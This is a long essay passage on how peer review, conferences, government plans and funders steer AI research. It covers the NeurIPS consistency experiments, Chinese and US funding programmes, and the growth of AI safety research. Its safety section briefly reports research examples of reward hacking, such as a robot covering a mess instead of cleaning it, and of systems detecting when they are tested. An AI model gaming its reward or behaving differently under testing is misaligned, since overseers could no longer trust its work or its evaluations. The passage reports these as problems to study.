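In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 submissions at random, split the reviewers and area chairs into two committees, and assigned the papers to both. Four papers dropped out before review. According to *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), both committees accepted 22 of the rest, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43.

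By 2021 NeurIPS was more than five times as large, so the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers.

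A disagreement rate of 23 per cent sounds tolerable, but most submissions are ones that both committees reject. Suppose each committee accepts a fraction a of the papers and the two disagree on a fraction d. Half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted, so the share of its accepted papers that the second would have rejected is

r = d / 2a.

In 2014, the two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26% of the papers they both reviewed, and each accepted about 26%, so about half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. If the committees had chosen papers at random, that share would have been about 74%.

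| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49–50% | 51% |
| The same share if both had drawn lots | about 74% | about 77% |

The committees therefore agreed more often than a lottery would have, but they still disagreed often. The 2021 figure may be slightly too high because, for 50 of the papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which could have made the two committees more likely to disagree.

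Being more selective would not help. In 2021, one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other chose as spotlights, a distinction above ordinary acceptance, according to the forum summary *NeurIPS2021 Experiment*. Reviewers can recognise weak papers fairly reliably, but their tastes differ when they choose among the good papers near the top. By the same logic, different programme chairs would probably have given most of the 2026 prizes to other papers.

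*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 papers and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, though they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but reviewers evidently could not predict which accepted papers their colleagues would use.

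Careless reviewing explains only part of this. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, a companion NeurIPS survey, found that co-authors also disagreed about which of their joint papers was better, and that they greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance.

### Luck and shared taste

These results make it hard to believe that reviewers could deliberately steer the field. Each reviewer sees only a few papers, and the next may undo the decision. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper. A paper that half of all committees would accept has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting in somewhere if its authors try three conferences in turn, and meanwhile anyone can read the preprint.

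But random errors cancel out over thousands of papers, while a preference that most reviewers share does not. Suppose authors submit 2,000 papers on a topic that reviewers find slightly dull, and 20 per cent get in instead of the usual 25. An author with five submissions can expect one acceptance instead of 1.25, and would not notice the difference. The conference accepts 400 papers on the topic instead of 500, a gap far larger than chance would produce. Vision reviewers around 2012 had a preference of this kind when they turned down LeCun's work on neural networks. It did not require coordination, and a single reviewer could not have ended it.

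Luck also gives authors a reason to submit more papers, since each one is another chance of acceptance. In 2026 IJCAI, another large and long-established AI conference, charged authors with several submissions $100 for each one after the first and gave the money to reviewers. Papers whose authors had no other submissions were free. The share of these papers rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and no corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, whereas eight or more had not been unusual before. The fee was trivial next to the cost of the research, but it seems to have had a large effect on how many papers people submitted, though not on what the papers were about.

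### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020, the NeurIPS programme chairs tried to change the content of papers directly by requiring each one to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Some papers discussed privacy, bias or misuse thoughtfully. Many contained only a few general sentences, and theoretical papers often stated that the question did not apply to them.

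The following year the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which also covers reproducibility and research ethics. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still tells authors to consider the harm their work might do, but lets them discuss it wherever it fits. This is more sensible for a paper such as a proof about convergence rates, but it also makes the requirement easier to satisfy without thinking.

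The organisers could make thousands of people write about harm, but they had no good way to make the answers matter. Few reviewers know much about the social effects of technology, and describing a serious danger could only lower an author's chance of acceptance. Authors also wrote the statements at the end of a project, when the money was spent and the results were known. A funder who asked the same question before paying for the work would have had more influence over it.

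The conference's code of ethics contains firmer rules. The organisers do not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and authors who hire crowdworkers must pay them at least the local minimum wage. The wage rule might have changed how Li's team labelled ImageNet. The weapons rule is easier to get around, because a better way to track moving objects is useful to an army even if the paper doesn't mention military uses.

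### Separate tracks

The organisers have had more success with separate tracks. Reviewers in the main track may mark down a carefully built dataset because it contains no new method, but it stands a better chance when it competes with other datasets. NeurIPS set up a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and it received 1,995 submissions in 2025. Papers in the 2026 track, renamed Evaluations and Datasets, won three of the conference's nine awards.

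In 2025 NeurIPS tried out a track for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. The chairs accepted 40 of about 500 eligible papers, or 8 per cent, a far lower rate than in the main track. In 2026 the track received 969 submissions. Its chairs required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and use AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. They rejected 178 papers without review after checking the text for signs of AI writing. NeurIPS also bans reviewers from using language models, except in one voluntary experiment, while ICLR allows reviewers to use them if they disclose it. Each conference can set its own rules on AI use, and authors who dislike them can submit elsewhere.

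A track lets the organisers create demand for a kind of paper without judging any particular idea. The amount of new work that results is harder to estimate, because many people who submit would have written the paper anyway. Employers, rather than the organisers, decide whether a position paper counts for as much as a main-track paper.

The main track now invites authors to label their contribution. One label is for risky ideas with preliminary results, and another is for negative results. Both resemble the way Lotfi and colleagues wanted original papers to be able to succeed without a good score. But according to the handbook, the bar for both is expected to be high, so a student with a risky idea and a safe one may well conclude that the safe one is still the better choice.

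### Choosing 102 workshops

The organisers openly balance topics when they choose workshops, which are small meetings on a single subject held at the end of the conference. For 2026 they had 454 valid proposals and accepted 102, or 22 per cent. They recruited 353 reviewers, gave each proposal to at least two of them, and then considered the balance among research areas, applications and theory as well as the reviews (NeurIPS, 2026). A proposal in an area with many others therefore faced stiffer competition than an equally good proposal in one with few.

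The workshop chairs choose much as Kitcher's planner would. They look at the whole list and can move a place from a crowded subject to a neglected one. Main-track reviewers instead compare each paper with a general standard, and nobody sets a quota for subjects such as optimisation or climate.

However, they can only choose from what people propose. Of the 48 workshops they picked for Sydney, 12, or a quarter, have "agent" or "agentic" in the title. Sokolov and Kogan classify 3.4 per cent of the main-track papers as being about AI agents. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is large. Workshops are meant to take up topics before the papers do, so the gap may be intended. Still, a deliberate effort at balance produced a programme with many workshops on the year's most popular subject.

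The workshop list does include climate change, power grids and the failures of AI in biology. A workshop needs only one room for a day and can give thirty people in a small research area a reason to meet, but it can't fund their research afterwards.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

For a few days in 2026, the conference's rules seemed to exclude a large number of Chinese researchers altogether.

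On 23 March, NeurIPS published the year's main-track handbook. Previous conferences had refused submissions only from organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The new handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers a wider set of sanctions. This went beyond the restrictions NeurIPS was required to follow, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains. As written, the rule would have stopped people at any institution listed in the tool from submitting, editing or reviewing papers. It caused outrage in China, where hundreds of companies and universities are on US trade blacklists.

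Over the next few days the CCF called on Chinese researchers to boycott the conference. People outside China objected too. On Thursday 26 March, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although the rule did not affect her. Others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

On Friday 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reports for Reuters that CAST promised to redirect the money to domestic conferences or to international ones that respect Chinese academics' rights. Soon afterwards, NeurIPS announced that it had published the rule by mistake after a miscommunication with its legal team. It restored the narrower restriction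 and wrote, "we deeply apologize for the alarm and impact".

None of the parties could settle the matter alone. The US government decides whom an American foundation may deal with, and neither the board nor the programme chairs can change that. The foundation could decide only whether to go further than the law required. CAST controlled travel money. The CCF controlled its ranking of conferences, and its members listened to it. Individual researchers decided where to submit their papers and whether to review without pay. A conference with more than 20,000 submissions could not function without those reviewers.

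The timing suggests that pressure from China worked, but NeurIPS's own explanation also fits the facts. Since the law did not require the wider rule, the organisers had nothing to lose by dropping it once they understood the difference. The protests may only have made them check the rule sooner. If the law had required the wider rule, a boycott would have forced the foundation to choose between losing its Chinese authors and breaking the law.

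That could still happen. The handbook still states that the foundation is subject to US sanctions and trade restrictions. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the organisers should have explained whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions. Such requests might succeed, since in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

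### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

The dispute ended about six weeks before the paper deadline, so authors had time to change their plans. A large Chinese boycott would probably have shown up in the size of the conference, but the main track grew by almost half, from 5,290 papers to 7,896. Growth elsewhere could still have hidden a smaller withdrawal, because the total isn't broken down by where authors work.

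Chinese institutions were present at NeurIPS 2026. Tie-Yan Liu, the head of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first person employed at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. An institute in Shenzhen contributed to one of the runner-up papers, according to 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026). But organisers choose speakers and prizewinners, so these examples are better evidence of the organisers' goodwill than of how many Chinese researchers submitted papers.

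The strongest step the CCF could have taken was to downgrade NeurIPS in its ranking. What happened at IJCAI gives some idea of the effect this might have had. The CCF had moved IJCAI from class A to class B, which Chinese academics debated for more than half a year. China still accounted for more than 4,000 submissions to the 2026 meeting, over 60 per cent of the total. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the ranking's influence on where Chinese researchers submit.

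The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, though it does rule out a mass departure within one year. Leiphone gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so the number might have been higher without the downgrade. Some authors had probably finished their papers before they heard about it. The new fee for multiple submissions came in at the same time and could have hidden an effect in either direction. Class B is still a recognised class, and a conference that the CCF removed entirely might do worse.

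China had the most registered participants at IJCAI, with 669, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer there. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the shortfall to the German consulate in Guangzhou, which had refused visas to many applicants.

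## National plans in China and the United States

The US and Chinese governments both affected NeurIPS in 2026 without any say in which papers it accepted. They also try to direct AI research openly. China has had a national plan for the field since 2017, while the United States has separate programmes that different agencies run and Congress funds individually. Large companies spend much more on AI than these programmes do, so both governments have also looked for ways to influence research they don't fund.

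### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets for three dates.

| Target year | Goal for research | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major advances in basic theory, and a world lead in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
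| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

A yuan was worth about 15 US cents at the time, so the 2030 target for the core industry was roughly $150 billion. The industry targets are the easiest to check. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at about 578 billion yuan in 2023, well above the target for 2025. But officials decide which businesses count as AI, and the industry can grow by selling more cameras and speakers without any change in what researchers study.

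The research agenda was so broad that most AI researchers could have fitted their work under one of its eight areas of basic theory, which included advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and the coordination of swarms of machines. Large language models were not a goal. Google researchers had published the transformer only a month earlier, and hardly anyone yet had reason to think that predicting text would matter so much.

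In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to lead particular areas: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba's cloud business for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The ministry added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies, including Huawei and Xiaomi, in 2019. Each was to build an "open innovation platform" of tools and data for smaller firms and researchers. Being named seems to have brought the companies official favour more than money, and it did not give any of them a monopoly.

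Other parts of the government turned the general goals into specific tasks. The industry ministry issued a three-year plan with product targets, such as 96 per cent average accuracy in recognizing Chinese speech by 2020. Unlike DARPA's speech contests, the ministry's plan specified no shared dataset for measuring accuracy, so researchers could not use the target to compare methods. The science ministry's first call for proposals under the national plan, in 2018, offered about 870 million yuan (some $125 million). In 2019 the education ministry approved new undergraduate degrees in AI at 35 universities.

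Local governments promised much larger sums. Tianjin alone announced a fund of 100 billion yuan in 2018. Such announcements are poor evidence of spending, because they often cover many years and include private money that officials hope to attract. Acharya and Arnold (2019), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the whole Chinese government, including the military, spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. The range is wide because China publishes little about this spending.

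State-backed laboratories do some of the research. The science ministry and the city of Beijing helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In 2021, well before ChatGPT, the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Wu Dao used only part of its network for each token, so the parameter count exaggerates its advantage over GPT-3, but the project shows that a state-backed laboratory was working on large models when this was still unusual.

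The plan was probably most useful to a mayor or a university president as a signal that Beijing would approve of AI projects. This makes its effect hard to measure, since AI was attracting money and students in most rich countries at the time.

### A company that planners did not name

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that has drawn the most attention abroad, was not on the ministry's list because it did not exist yet. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In 2024 he told an interviewer that the company had never had a problem with money, but that the American ban on advanced chips was a problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Liang attended a meeting with China's premier on the day R1 came out, after the company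 had already developed the model.

The case is good evidence that the planners could not identify the most important companies in advance. Their record with the companies they did name is mixed. Baidu now runs driverless taxis in several cities, as they had hoped. They chose Alibaba to work on managing cities, but it became one of the world's leading developers of open-weight language models.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence that the plan didn't matter. One of the plan's stated principles was that companies should take the lead in choosing technical routes, and DeepSeek did. A study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China, so public universities had trained most of its staff. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, had worked on Wu Dao. But China had strong engineering schools long before 2017, and Liang might well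 have found the same people without any plan.

Backing the wrong companies does less harm if others remain free to try something else and can find the money. DeepSeek had funding from its founder's hedge fund, but a group with the same idea and no such funding would have depended much more on whether officials liked it.

### From research to adoption

Chinese policy has since put more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of introducing AI throughout the economy and government. The guidelines set a target penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but do not specify how to measure it. The first of the policy's six areas is science, which is treated mainly as another field in which to apply AI.

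In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party repeated the call for AI Plus. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a few technologies where China depends on foreign suppliers, including chips and basic software. The national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. Researchers seeking public money now have good reason to propose AI applications or replacements for American components. A proposal for a different kind of learning algorithm fits these priorities less easily, although the plan also supports basic research.

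Public investment funds have grown too. In January 2025 the Chinese government set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A month later Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

### The separate American channels

No American document has the standing of China's 2017 plan. The nearest equivalent is the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the government published in 2016 and revised in 2019 and 2023. It lists broad aims, such as long-term investment in basic research, but agencies have to get the money from Congress. In April 2025 the government asked for comments on a new version, which would concentrate on work that companies were unlikely to do because it offered no quick commercial return.

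The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic research at American universities, mostly by inviting proposals and having other researchers judge them. Since 2020 it has also set up more than two dozen National AI Research Institutes, which study subjects from farming to the theory of machine learning and receive about $20 million each over five years. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,500 grants, many because they no longer matched the administration's priorities.

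That year the administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while keeping AI research at its existing level. AI's share of the budget would have more than doubled with no increase in AI funding. Congress provided about $8.75 billion instead. In October 2026 the administration was again trying to halve the NSF's budget, according to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026).

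In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion for AI research over several years, with an emphasis on systems that could explain their decisions or cope with unfamiliar situations. It also still runs contests, as it did for speech recognition in the 1980s. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build programs that find and repair security flaws in widely used software. The finalists' programs found 86 per cent of the flaws the organizers had planted, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier, and also found 18 real ones. The winning team received $4 million, which is a small sum for a large company but enough to attract universities.

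The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 actions, most of them about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. For researchers, it recommends better scientific datasets, support for open-weight models, and a DARPA-led programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It provides no money for any of this. Polanyi's 1945 list of neglected subjects also came without funding, but a White House plan can influence what agencies request in their next budgets.

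The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give universities the computing they lack. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF began a pilot a year later with help from companies, including $30 million in computing and services from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By mid-2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research projects. The NSF then invited bids for a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. The money would pay for staff to run the service, but agencies and companies would still have to provide most of the machines.

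### The Genesis Mission

The largest recent American effort is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. That would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, but there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. Counting papers would be especially misleading, because AI can also help people write more of them.

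The administration announced the problems and much of the money together. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges that include the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials, and faster design of nuclear weapon components. Bernal might have approved of much of this list, apart from the weapons, though he expected only a socialist government to draw up such a list.

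The $5 billion is harder to trace than the problems. Skinner (2026) reported that the first 278 projects would share up to that amount, but the figure was for all agencies. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) notes that the largest award, $60 million for nuclear energy, was about a fifth of the total for the 278 projects, which puts that total near $300 million. The energy and defence departments, the NSF and NASA named sums that week totalling about $2.4 billion. More than half of that, $1.3 billion, was planned Defense Department spending for fiscal year 2027, for which Congress had not yet passed a budget.

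| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| First 278 Genesis projects | About $300 million | Awarded July 2026 |
| Twelve larger Genesis projects | $159 million | Awarded October 2026 |
| NSF's 20 automated laboratories | $400 million | Four years |
| Defense Department's planned contribution | $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 |
| All federal commitments to Genesis | More than $5 billion | Several years |
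| OpenAI's computing for research and development | About $5 billion | 2024 |
| Alphabet's capital spending | About $91 billion | 2025 |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent as much about every 20 days as the federal government has committed to Genesis in total. Much of Alphabet's spending was on data centres for customers, so OpenAI's spending on research computing is a fairer comparison. OpenAI spent about as much on research computing in one year as 20 federal agencies have promised Genesis over several years.

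Companies also supply much of what Genesis offers researchers. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) puts partners' contributions of AI tools and computing at $2.5 billion by November 2026, several times what the department had awarded to projects. An earlier total of $800 million consisted of cloud credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). A cloud credit probably costs the company less than its face value. It also encourages scientists to build their methods around that company's products, much as free software and open-weight models do.

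By its first anniversary, Genesis had 297 projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux. The department's main call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, so fewer than 6 per cent could succeed. Universities led 168 of the first 278 projects. The first awards were four months old, so it was too early to judge the projects' results.

Most of the projects also apply AI to another science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the 12 larger awards. One team will simulate a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will build a system to run particle accelerators. These projects may well produce new learning methods. But Genesis seems likely to change priorities in physics and biology more than in machine learning, and AI Plus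 has a similar emphasis.

Whether the money for the Genesis Mission is new matters a lot to physicists and biologists. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) interviewed Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the programme. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it. If those reports are right, part of the programme's funding would otherwise have gone to scientists with no use for AI.

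### Who chooses the projects

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published the report *Science: A New Golden Age*. It recommends giving more money to individual scientists, start-ups and independent institutes, and less to what he calls "a narrow set of legacy institutions." Kratsios and the White House budget director told agencies to build the administration's research priorities into their budget requests for 2028.

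One proposal is a "golden ticket", which would let a reviewer recommend an unconventional project that a panel might reject. The NSF is testing this. If reviewers' tastes differ as much as they did in the NeurIPS experiments, projects strongly favored by one reviewer will be more diverse than those a whole panel finds acceptable.

A separate proposal could have the opposite effect. In *Europe voices concerns on changes to US federal grant rules*, Moran reports on a draft rule that would give political appointees the final say on federal grants, instead of expert reviewers. Appointees who all work from the same list of presidential priorities would tend to reject the same kinds of research, and would probably know less about the science than expert reviewers.

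### Buying, chips and visas

Governments influence research as large customers as well as through grants. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In China, police forces buy a great deal of face recognition software. Their contracts can give suppliers surveillance data as well as money, and the data helps suppliers develop software for other customers. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that firms whose police contracts gave them access to more of this data went on to produce more commercial software than firms whose contracts gave them less.

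Access to computing can work in the same way. NAIRR's first call for projects was for work on safe and trustworthy AI, so researchers with other topics had to wait. Allocating computing to a named topic gives people a reason to change what they work on. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies could spend on computing. A voucher with few conditions supports whatever its holder was already doing.

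American export controls were meant to restrict Chinese AI research, but they have probably affected it more than many grants have. From October 2022 the United States blocked sales of the best AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a version with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these and wrote its own low-level code to manage the traffic between them. Scarce chips made efficiency more valuable, and DeepSeek published much of what it learned. Still, the controls aren't the only reason for this work, since efficient training saves money everywhere and American labs work hard on it too.

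Visas and access to laboratories affect who does the research. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers the following month. AIP reports that the House of Representatives has voted 216 to 212 to pass a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of the Energy Department's laboratories, though the Senate could still change it. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are taking part in Genesis, so a ban could make some projects harder to staff.

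### Whether researchers follow the money

The best evidence on whether targeted funding changes what scientists study comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how American biomedical scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants for specific topics. Some changed topics, but it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different one. Many did not apply. Scientists who had spent years learning a subject would have lost part of that advantage by switching.

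A grant may have less effect than its size suggests. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applicants who narrowly won a grant from the same agency with those who narrowly missed one. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, probably because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other funding. Jacob and Lefgren measured how much the applicants published, but not what they studied.

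Machine learning may be different because its researchers often change methods within a year, as the ImageNet contestants did, so redirecting them could cost less. But they also have better-paid alternatives, which would make a grant less attractive. There is no comparable evidence for the Chinese plan or for Genesis. China's science ministry named the companies it chose but did not publish a list of those that narrowly missed selection, and the AI boom makes comparisons before and after 2017 almost useless.

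Genesis could provide a good test of whether funding changes what researchers work on. If the Energy Department released its reviewers' scores, economists could compare what teams just above and below the cut-off worked on over the next few years. The 5,000 submissions show only that researchers are willing to describe their work in terms of AI when there is money for it. Some will have changed direction, while others will only have retitled existing projects. Kratsios and the budget director have asked agencies to do more research on which funding programmes work, so a study like this would fit their instructions.

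### The Kyoto statement

In October 2026 the United States promoted parts of this agenda abroad. At a science forum in Japan, 17 countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom among them, but not China or India.

The governments agreed to try different kinds of funding, including long grants, fast grants and prizes. They also pledged to support promising young scientists and to give researchers more access to data, computing and "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. They welcomed "metascience", the study of how research works.

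The one-page statement doesn't appear to bind anyone. None of the promises that IANS reports comes with a sum, a deadline or a penalty, and a government could keep most of them by continuing programmes it already has. The statement also leaves each country to choose its own research problems, so it does little to coordinate who works on what.

Its critics are more worried about how the White House will use it. Rønning (2026), in *Vitenskapsakademiet ber Norge stå opp mot omstridt Trump-initiativ*, reports that the wording echoes Kratsios's July report. Germany's main research funder said it would watch whether the United States used the statement to justify funding changes that weaken universities' independence. Stand Up for Science, a group of researchers opposed to the administration's policies, feared that the White House would cite foreign support in its arguments at home. Annelin Eriksen,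 the head of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, wanted her government to publicly refuse to join. Norway's education ministry replied that the government had not considered whether to join, and that the White House had said Norway could join later.

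## The effort to make AI safety a research priority

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, including future and more capable ones, from causing serious harm. It is a long-term problem because its benefits come late and are widely shared. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, found that safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979, without NeurIPS). Campaigners, wealthy donors, AI companies and governments all tried to bring about this increase, but most of the recent papers come from researchers with no known tie to the specialist safety organizations.

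### From an open letter to testable problems

Before 2015, the people who worried most about very advanced AI were philosophers and independent writers, and few of them published at machine learning conferences. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, invited some of them to Puerto Rico to meet leading AI researchers. The institute then published an open letter in favour of research on safe and beneficial AI. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), more than 8,000 people signed it.

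An agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark accompanied the letter and divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking whether engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking whether they built the right system. Security means keeping outsiders from tampering with it, and control means fixing it if it turns out to be wrong. The agenda also covered jobs, law and self-driving cars, so researchers who thought superhuman AI was centuries away could comfortably sign the letter.

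The letter came with funding. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The number of applications suggests that some researchers were willing to work on the subject if they had funding. But the grants did not lead to a surge in safety research, since four years later safety papers were still only 0.3 per cent of the total at the three conferences.

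In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. This is a harmful side effect.
- It might cover a mess instead of removing it if its reward depends on seeing no mess. This is reward hacking.
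- Its owner can't check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting. This is unsafe exploration.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. This is a failure under distributional shift.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed experiments for each problem it described. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could simulate a room full of vases, tell a program only to move a block, and see whether it learns to avoid the vases. A doctoral student could do this in a few months and publish the result without any opinion about superintelligence. DeepMind researchers built a set of similar simulated environments the following year.

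The translation had a drawback, because we may learn little from a program that spares simulated vases about a system that understands its situation and can detect when people are testing it. It also favoured the problems that were easiest to score. From 2020 to 2022, the largest branch of safety research at the three conferences was adversarial robustness, which mostly studies how small changes to an input can fool a model. Like DARPA's speech teams, researchers in that area had standard datasets and could report an error rate.

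### One large funder

Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1.2 million to the 2015 grants. It made AI risk one of its priorities in 2016 and gave about $5.6 million that year to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

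The LessWrong analysis searched the safety papers' acknowledgements for funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in 10 and 8. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy rejected therefore had few comparable alternatives, and the whole field could easily neglect whatever Open Philanthropy's staff overlooked.

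Even so, 120 papers is only about 5 per cent of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the specialist organizations or funders on the analysts' list. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The analysts estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the overall pattern. Philanthropy may still have mattered indirectly, by paying for the early work and training the people later researchers learned from.

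### How the community organized itself

For most of this time, safety researchers had few of the institutions that other fields rely on. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described them as a nascent community that held workshops at the big conferences but had no conference of its own.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four ways the AI safety community has built its field: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. In its account, a typical recruit is a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and ends up building language models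 at a company.

Posting work on forums eased the problem of delayed credit, because readers could reward it within days. CIFAR's meetings had done something similar for neural networks. But these readers also shared many of the writer's assumptions, and a forum post doesn't have to convince a sceptical reviewer.

Ahmed and colleagues worry about how much influence the AI safety community has gained over companies and governments. They note that much of the community's expansion in 2022 was paid for by the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, shortly before FTX collapsed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which is more sympathetic, suggests that by building their own ecosystem, these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

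One of those strengths is checking other people's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) classified ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie classified the papers alone and the sample was small, but the statistical upper bound for the share of papers citing independent checks was only 28 per cent.

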